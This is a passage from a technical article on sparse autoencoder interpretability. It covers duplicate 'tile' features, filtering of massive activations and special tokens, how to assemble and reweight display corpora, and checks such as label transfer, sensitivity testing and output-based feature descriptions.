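A constant vector seems to need only one feature, but there are many other ways to build it. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, and take two features with the directions

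$$d_{+} = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_{-} = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

Their sum is $2\cos\theta\, v$. The parts along $u$ cancel, so the pair reconstructs $v$ exactly for any $u$ and any $\theta$ below 90 degrees. Limiting only the number of active features doesn't favor any one of these solutions, and each SAE training run arrives at a different one. Adding a penalty on activation size made the important features far more repeatable in GPT-2, which supports this explanation.

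As a result, someone reading dashboards sees dozens of features that have the same top examples but don't each represent a separate concept. Delisle and Tan call these features tiles. Each of their ten models had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1 percent of the features that fire.

Readers will see tiles more often than that share suggests, because researchers often look first at the features whose removal harms the model's predictions most. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features by this measure had no match in another training run. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the ranking, the percentage of features with a match rose from 5.5 to 70 percent, without retraining.

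Tiles can also be hard to label. In Pythia 1.4B, labels for the 100 most important features separated active from inactive passages with a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. After the researchers retrained the SAE without the dominant direction, the score for its top 100 was 0.73. The same change lowered the scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, so removing the direction doesn't always produce features that are easier to label.

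Comparing each feature's direction with the dominant one can identify likely tiles without retraining. Delisle and Tan flag a feature if the squared cosine similarity is at least 0.01, which affects 0.7 to 3.9 percent of the features that fire. Flagging these features seems better than deleting them, since the cut-off may also catch features with a meaning of their own.

### Filtering tokens by the length of their vectors

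A norm filter removes massive activations wherever they occur. It drops token $t$ if its vector is much longer than usual:

$$\lVert x(t) \rVert_2 > c \cdot \operatorname{median}_s \lVert x(s) \rVert_2$$

*Qwen-Scope* reports filtering out extremely long vectors during training. They occurred most often in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, especially at the first token. The Qwen Team doesn't give its cut-off, so Delisle and Tan tried three values of $c$ on SAEs for Qwen3 8B:

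| Layer | Cut-off $c$ | Tokens removed | Share of variance in the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | no filter | none | 99.7% |
| 7 | 5, 10 or 20 | 0.80% | 2.9% |
| 18 | no filter | none | 99.1% |
| 18 | 5, 10 or 20 | 0.82% | 2.5% |
| 30 | no filter | none | 75.0% |
| 30 | 5 or 10 | 0.82% | about 8% |
| 30 | 20 | almost none | 74.9% |

In the two earlier layers, all three cut-offs give the same result because the long vectors are so much longer than the rest. At layer 30 the gap is smaller, and a cut-off of 20 misses the long vectors. A researcher should check the distribution of lengths at each layer before choosing a cut-off.

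The windows had 128 tokens, so first tokens made up 0.78 percent of the text. The filter evidently removed little else, and masking the first position would probably have worked almost as well for this model. Masking only that position may not work for Qwen2.5 7B, an earlier generation of the same family.

The unfiltered results also show why the display should use a filter similar to the one used in training. At layer 7, the SAEs' squared error on all tokens was slightly larger than the variance. With the filter, the SAEs left 21 to 24 percent of the variance unexplained.

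For other public SAEs, Delisle and Tan divided the share of variance unexplained outside the dominant direction by the share unexplained overall. A ratio near 1 means the direction no longer distorts the total. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, although one middle layer of Gemma 2 9B reached about 1.6. For unfiltered Qwen-Scope, the median was 98.8.

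Gemma Scope 2 had a median ratio $R$ of 2.1, even though the test excluded start, end and padding tokens. If the SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, that direction holds about $1 - 1/R$ of the variance, or roughly half here. Some of the dominant signal must therefore lie in ordinary tokens. The test covered only three layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, so it doesn't show whether the larger models have the same problem.

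### Padding, end-of-text tokens and document starts

Padding tokens should never be counted. If passages average 79 tokens and the program pads them to 128, 38 percent of all positions are padding. A feature that fires on 1 percent of real tokens would appear to fire on only 0.6 percent, and one that fires on padding would look extremely dense. The program already records which positions are padding, and using that record to remove them is safer than removing them by position.

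An end-of-text token separates documents. Unlike the BOS vector, its vector can reflect the document that just ended, so its examples may contain real information, such as the kind of document. But if an SAE's training excluded this token, as in Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, the SAE's feature values on it are unreliable, and the display should exclude it too.

When several documents share a window and the researcher blocks attention between them, each document's first token can attend only to itself. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens was enough to turn it into an attention sink. A 2,048-token window holds about seven 300-token documents, so a mask on position zero covers only one of about seven first tokens.

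Some models also spread the sink over several tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) describes models that needed their first four tokens to keep working on very long text; one or two weren't enough. The paper suggests that these models had no consistent first token in training. Llama 2's developers added a start marker to each paragraph but then cut the text into windows, so the first token was mostly random. For such a model, comparing vector lengths at the first few positions can help show whether masking only one is enough.

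### Template tokens in chat transcripts

Chat templates use special tokens to mark where each turn starts and ends. In Gemma's format, four tokens come before the user's first word: BOS, a turn marker, the word "user" and a newline. If there is no system prompt, these tokens have the same activation vectors in every conversation, so examples collected from them are as repetitive as those from BOS. A fixed system prompt of 200 tokens would add 200 more positions where the activations never change.

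Unlike the first token, the template tokens after the user's message can attend to the whole request, so features at these positions may represent what kind of request it was and how the model is about to answer. In the Qwen 1.5 experiment, for example, the chat SAE's features for harmful requests were most active on formatting tokens just before a refusal.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is. They trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Forty percent of the features that it assigned only to the chat model fired mainly on template tokens, and 67 percent had at least a third of their activations on these tokens.

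In their examples, one feature was strongly active on the template tokens after a request for bomb-making instructions but not after a hostile remark about a nationality, and another did the opposite. Both features are related to refusal, and readers need to see examples of both kinds, with the template tokens visible, to tell them apart.

The team also tested whether template tokens affect the model's answers. They took the base model's activations, replaced only those at template tokens with the chat model's, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the features they were comparing did. A gap remained, so template tokens account for much of the chat behaviour but not all of it.

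These percentages come from one layer of a small model and cover only chat-specific features, so the share among all SAE features is probably much lower. Even so, hiding every template token would remove the main evidence for many of the features that matter most in a chat model.

Keeping them also has drawbacks. Suppose a feature fires only on the five template tokens between a request and its reply. In conversations of 200 tokens its firing rate is 2.5 percent, but in conversations of 40 tokens it is 12.5 percent, enough to count as dense. These tokens can also crowd out examples from the request itself. Separate lists for template tokens and ordinary text, each with its own firing rate, would avoid this. The display window for a template token should extend far enough back to include the request, or every example will show the same few markers.

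Whether the template list is reliable depends on the SAE's training text. In the FAST experiments, the SAE trained on the Pile reconstructed special tokens far less accurately than those trained on conversations. If a template token activates a feature of such an SAE, it is worth checking the reconstruction error at that token before interpreting the example.

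## How should a corpus for feature examples be assembled and checked?

Researchers can treat template tokens and ordinary text as two sources by keeping a separate list of examples for each. They can do the same for code, chat and each language. The best way to build a display corpus depends on what they want to learn.

### Four designs

| Design | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's training corpus | what each feature responded to in training, and which features probably died | how features behave on other kinds of text |
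| Text from the intended use | what a feature does where people will rely on it | everything else the feature responds to |
| One broad mixture | uses of a feature that a narrow corpus would miss | differences between sources, since one source can supply all the top examples |
| A separate list for each source | meanings and firing rates that change with the source | rare features, if each source gets few tokens |

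The SAE's training corpus is a natural starting point because the SAE reconstructs activations on that text best, although outsiders need a public substitute when the corpus is private. Text from the intended use matters more when someone plans to act on a feature. Suppose a company uses a feature to flag medical advice in a chatbot's replies. By checking chat transcripts, the company can discover that the feature also fires on recipes, which would cause false alarms. It won't discover this way that the feature fires on veterinary papers, but it may not need to know that.

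The best default seems to be a separate list of examples for each source, including the training corpus and text from the intended use. Researchers can pool these lists later, but they can split a pooled list only if they recorded the source of every window. The main drawback is reading time, since five sources with 20 examples each make 100 passages per feature. Automatic labels are relatively cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimated $200 per million features, so a separate label for each of five sources would cost about $1,000 per million features.

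### Dividing a fixed budget of tokens

Suppose a feature fires on one in 10,000 code tokens and nowhere else, and the researcher can afford to process 10 million tokens. The share of code largely determines whether the feature gets enough examples:

| | 1% code | 20% code |
|---|---|---|
| Code tokens | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Expected firings | 10 | 200 |
| Firing rate in the sample | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50,000 |
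| Firing rate reweighted to 1% code | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Typical random error in the rate | 32% | 7% |

Ten firings are too few for a pipeline like Paulo and colleagues', which needs 40 active passages to label a feature and 100 more to score the label. Two hundred firings are enough if they occur in separate passages, but if they come in bursts of ten, they fill only about 20 passages. The researcher would then need about 14 million code tokens to get the required 140 passages.

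The extra code reduces the other text from 9.9 million tokens to 8 million, so a feature that fires only on that text still keeps about four-fifths of its firings.

Oversampling does make the code feature look 20 times as common as it is in the original mixture. To correct this, the researcher measures the firing rate in each source and combines the rates using the original shares:

$$\hat{p}_i = \sum_j w_j \, \frac{k_{ij}}{N_j}$$

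Here $w_j$ is source $j$'s share of the original mixture, $N_j$ is the number of tokens sampled from it, and $k_{ij}$ is the number of those tokens on which feature $i$ fires. For the code feature, this gives $0.01 \times 200 / 2{,}000{,}000$, or one in a million. This estimate is more precise than one from the original mixture because it uses 200 firings instead of 10. The errors in the table assume independent firings, so both errors would be larger if firings came in bursts.

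The same correction works for features that fire in several sources. The bracket feature fired on 8 percent of code tokens and 0.6 percent of news tokens. In a sample with 20 percent code, it fires on 2.08 percent of tokens, and reweighting to 1 percent code lowers that rate to 0.67 percent.

The researcher can get a representative sample across the activation range by drawing active tokens with weights of $w_j / v_j$, where $v_j$ is the source's share of the sample. Each code token then has a weight of 0.05, and every other token has a weight of about 1.24. Reweighting can't recover a source that the sample left out, and it doesn't correct a list of top examples, where the extra code can still take up places.

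### Four checks before trusting the examples

The first check is to compare the SAE's reconstruction error and L0 on each source with those on its training corpus, or a close substitute, because a feature's values mean less where the SAE works badly. If the SAE has a fixed number of active features, only the error is informative. The error should exclude tokens with extremely long vectors. An SAE can have good averages and still miss a concept, as the Pile SAE did with refusals.

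A large difference in a feature's firing rate between sources shows where to look for a second meaning. Counting the documents in which the feature fires, as well as the tokens, shows whether a high rate comes from bursts in a few documents. A feature that never fires in a small sample may still fire in a larger one. Equal rates don't prove that the feature means the same thing in both sources, so someone still has to read the examples.

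A useful test for duplicates is to compare passages backwards from their active tokens and count how many tokens match, since later text can't affect an activation. As a baseline, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) reports that among pairs of examples for the same feature, 18 percent had at least two matching tokens and 3.7 percent had at least five.

A list of 20 examples contains 190 pairs, so about seven would normally match on five tokens or more. If 17 of the 20 are copies of a licence header, at least 136 pairs will match. Keeping one copy and printing the number removed still shows that the passage is common. Exact matching misses copies with small changes, such as a different name or year, and can remove useful examples for a feature that responds to a fixed phrase.

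**Labels across corpora.** The last check is to write a label from corpus A and score it on corpus B. The right comparison is with a label written from B and scored on other passages from B:

$$\text{transfer loss} = S(B \to B) - S(A \to B)$$

On code, the bracket feature's label from news scored 0.5 and its label from code scored 0.9, so using the news label lowered the score by 0.4. Comparing the news label's scores on news and code could mislead, because labels may score lower on code for every feature.

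The active and inactive test passages must come from the same corpus. If a feature activates on brackets, but the active passages are code and the inactive ones are news, a scoring model can get every answer right from the label "program code", even though the label doesn't mention brackets. Paulo and colleagues suggest making the test harder by taking inactive passages from the examples of features with similar directions.

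They also compared their scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by detection at 0.59. A cheaper test based on text embeddings reached only 0.32, so it is a poor choice for deciding whether a particular label transfers. Detection with 100 passages costs an estimated $588 per 100,000 features. Scoring two labels per feature on two corpora takes four such tests, or about $24 for a sample of 1,000 features.

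This check still requires a feature to have enough active passages in both corpora, so it excludes many of the features most likely to differ between them. A label that transfers between news and code may still fail on chat.

### Testing features on newly written text

The checks so far use existing text. Tian and colleagues instead generated new passages similar to a feature's examples and measured the fraction on which the feature fired, which they call the feature's sensitivity. A feature for harmful requests might have excellent examples and still miss half of all harmful requests, and a reader could not tell this from the examples alone.

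For each feature, they searched 2 million tokens in sequences of 128 and kept 15 short passages: ten of the strongest and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. Each passage had ten tokens on either side of the active one. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new ones. They didn't give the model a label for the feature, because automatic labels were sometimes too general and made the new text less likely to activate the feature.

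The main test used an SAE with about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with examples from the Pile. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 were kept because they had at least 15 examples and still fired on at least 90 percent of their shortened passages. Most of these had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (about 2 percent) fired on a fifth or fewer. Low sensitivity is therefore a problem for some features with good labels, but not for most.

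Sensitivity was almost unrelated to firing rate, and its correlation with the label score was only 0.24. It also fell as SAEs grew:

| SAE width | Average sensitivity | Features excluded by the filters |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 features | 0.92–0.94 | 51% |
| 1 million features | 0.85–0.87 | 79% |

The decline remained after the team adjusted for differences in firing rate, and it also appeared in all seven types of SAE tested in a separate collection of smaller SAEs. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, where a broad feature, such as one for mathematics, stays off because a narrower one, such as one for algebra, fires instead. On a dashboard built from algebra textbooks, the mathematics feature could appear inactive even though the text is about mathematics.

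People rated 102 passages, without knowing their source, to test whether the generated ones resembled the real examples. They judged 79 percent of the generated passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83 percent of real examples. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated. The generated text wasn't mostly copied either, since 3.1 percent of the pairs of generated passages and real examples matched on five tokens or more, slightly less than among pairs of real examples.

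Some failures may have occurred because the generated passages were too short. In about 30 percent of them, five or fewer tokens came before the word meant to activate the feature, and failures were more common in these passages. Of the eight features with good labels and zero sensitivity, three may have failed because the passages began with the target text.

The filters also favour common features that don't need much context. The code feature from the budget example would fire only about twice in 2 million tokens if 1 percent of the corpus were code, so the filters would remove it. With 20 percent code, it would fire about 40 times and could stay in.

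A high score doesn't show that the display corpus was broad enough. The prompt limited GPT-4.1-mini to the kinds of variation already in the examples. If it saw only news examples of the bracket feature, it would write more news, and the feature could score close to 1 without anyone learning that it fires on code. Generating text separately from each source's examples would help, but it wouldn't cover sources that nobody has sampled.

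### Describing a feature by what it does to the output

A feature's direction also affects which words the model predicts, and researchers can measure this effect without searching for passages that activate the feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to do so.

The simpler one, VocabProj, converts the feature's direction $d_i$ into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

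$$s_i = W_U \, \text{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activation vector into token scores, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step just before it. A labelling model then reads the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. This takes one matrix multiplication and no display corpus.

The other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, and records which tokens' scores change most. The passages come from the Pile and don't have to activate the feature.

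Neuronpedia's dashboards show the tokens that each feature promotes. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B "configuration files", and the tokens it promotes most include "config", "Configuration" and "getConfig". These tokens are evidence for the label that doesn't depend on the display corpus.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the model being studied wrote one set of texts with the feature turned up and one set for each of two other features. A judge had to pick the set that matched the label, and guessing would succeed a third of the time.

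Labels from examples usually did better than output-based labels on the input test but did worse on the output test. For Gemma 2 SAEs that read the activation vector between layers, labels from the two output methods combined passed the input test for 53 percent of features, only 3.5 points below labels from examples. Giving the labelling model both the examples and the VocabProj tokens raised the pass rate to 67 percent.

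A feature's label from activation examples can differ from its output label because the text that activates a feature can differ from the words it promotes. One feature fired on text about business competition and promoted words about war, so it seems to represent expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a manual comparison of 100 features, the two labels were similar for 41 and had no clear relation for 13. For another 23, the output label was a more general version of the label from examples. For the remaining 23, the labels described different parts of a larger meaning, as in the war example.

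The team also tried to activate 1,850 Gemma 2 2B features that looked dead on Neuronpedia. For each feature, they used the output methods to produce 150 sentences and 1,450 random combinations of tokens. Of the features that read the vector between layers, 62 percent activated on at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9 percent of those that read the output of the MLPs, the parts of the model that process each token separately.

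Many of these features therefore weren't dead, but 73 percent of those that fired did so on a prompt with just BOS and one other token, which is unlike ordinary text. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some may have fired by chance. The result is better evidence that the features can fire than of what they mean. Running the same number of prompts made from unrelated tokens would show how much the output methods helped.

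Output methods also work poorly for features that don't correspond to words, such as position features. VocabProj is less reliable in early layers, where the direction passes through many more layers before it affects the output. The output test is also noisy. Nor can we learn everything that triggers a feature from its effect. For example, if the bracket feature promotes a closing bracket in both news and code, its output won't show that it fires more strongly in code.

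Some features are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words about reputation, but its examples show no simple pattern, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. When a feature's examples are unclear, it therefore makes sense to look at the tokens it promotes before concluding that the corpus is the problem.

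### What current tools record and set

*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a guide to the widely used open-source library SAELens, describes a configuration file that stores an SAE's training settings, including the dataset and context length a researcher needs to match the display to the training. The standard loading function used to return this configuration and a list of firing rates along with the SAE. Since version 6, it returns only the SAE by default, and users have to call another function to get the rest.

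The training dataset can also become the display corpus by default. In an older version of SAELens, the code that supplies text to the model used the dataset in the configuration unless the user chose another. This is convenient, but examples from the training dataset alone won't show how a feature behaves on other text.

A dataset's name doesn't determine how its text was split into windows. The library's list of ready-made datasets includes versions of OpenWebText with windows of 1,024, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. Its example for preparing new data uses 128-token windows, with BOS at the start of each and an end-of-text token between documents. According to the guide, users should adapt these settings to their model, so copying the example unchanged could produce text in the wrong format for that model.

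The basic example for *SAEDashboard*, the software behind Neuronpedia's dashboards, takes text that the user has already tokenized. The finished page may not show the text's source or how it was prepared unless the user records this separately. The version that produces pages for Neuronpedia takes a dataset path, and its example uses 1,000 prompts. This version also has a sparsity threshold, which users should report if it removes features from the results.

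Neuronpedia's pages show how much the settings vary:

| Dashboard | Prompts of 128 tokens | Total tokens | Training context listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B chat, SAE feature | 24,576 | 3.1 million | 1,024 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE feature | 24,576 | 3.1 million | 1,024 tokens |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder feature | 16,384 | 2.1 million | none ("No Configuration Found") |

Neuronpedia also has a Gemma 2 2B dashboard with 36,864 prompts, or 4.7 million tokens. Its Llama page lists SlimPajama as both the display and training corpus, but the display windows are only an eighth as long as the training windows. Features that need distant context may therefore appear inactive. Neuronpedia's transcoder page doesn't give enough information to check for such a mismatch.

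Delphi's example in *Automated Interpretability* processes 10 million tokens in windows of 256, taken from the first 1 percent of a dataset rather than a random 1 percent. If the dataset is sorted by source, the sample could contain only one kind of text.

Activations are harder to trace to their source text when they come from large models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* explains that software for serving these models merges tokens from many requests into one long sequence and splits long prompts across several passes. Unless the program collecting activations stores a document identifier and position with each one, it can attach a feature's value to the wrong passage.

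### What a dashboard should state

A reader needs seven facts to interpret a feature's examples and firing rate. The last column shows which of them appear on the Gemma 2 9B chat page.

| Fact | What to state | On the Gemma page? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | the exact base or chat model, the layer and the SAE | yes |
| Corpus and sampling | the datasets, the share of each source and how documents were chosen | dataset only |
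| Token count | the total, and the number from each source | total only |
| Window length | the context window and the display window | context window only |
| Packing | whether windows join documents, and whether attention crosses between them | no |
| Special tokens | which ones the model reads, and which ones the examples and rates leave out | no |
| Filters | rules for duplicates, long vectors and rare features | no |

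For the code feature in the budget example, the sampling entry could be "20 percent code, 80 percent other text, random documents from each". The firing rate would then need a note that it is reweighted to 1 percent code, because the raw rate is 20 times higher.
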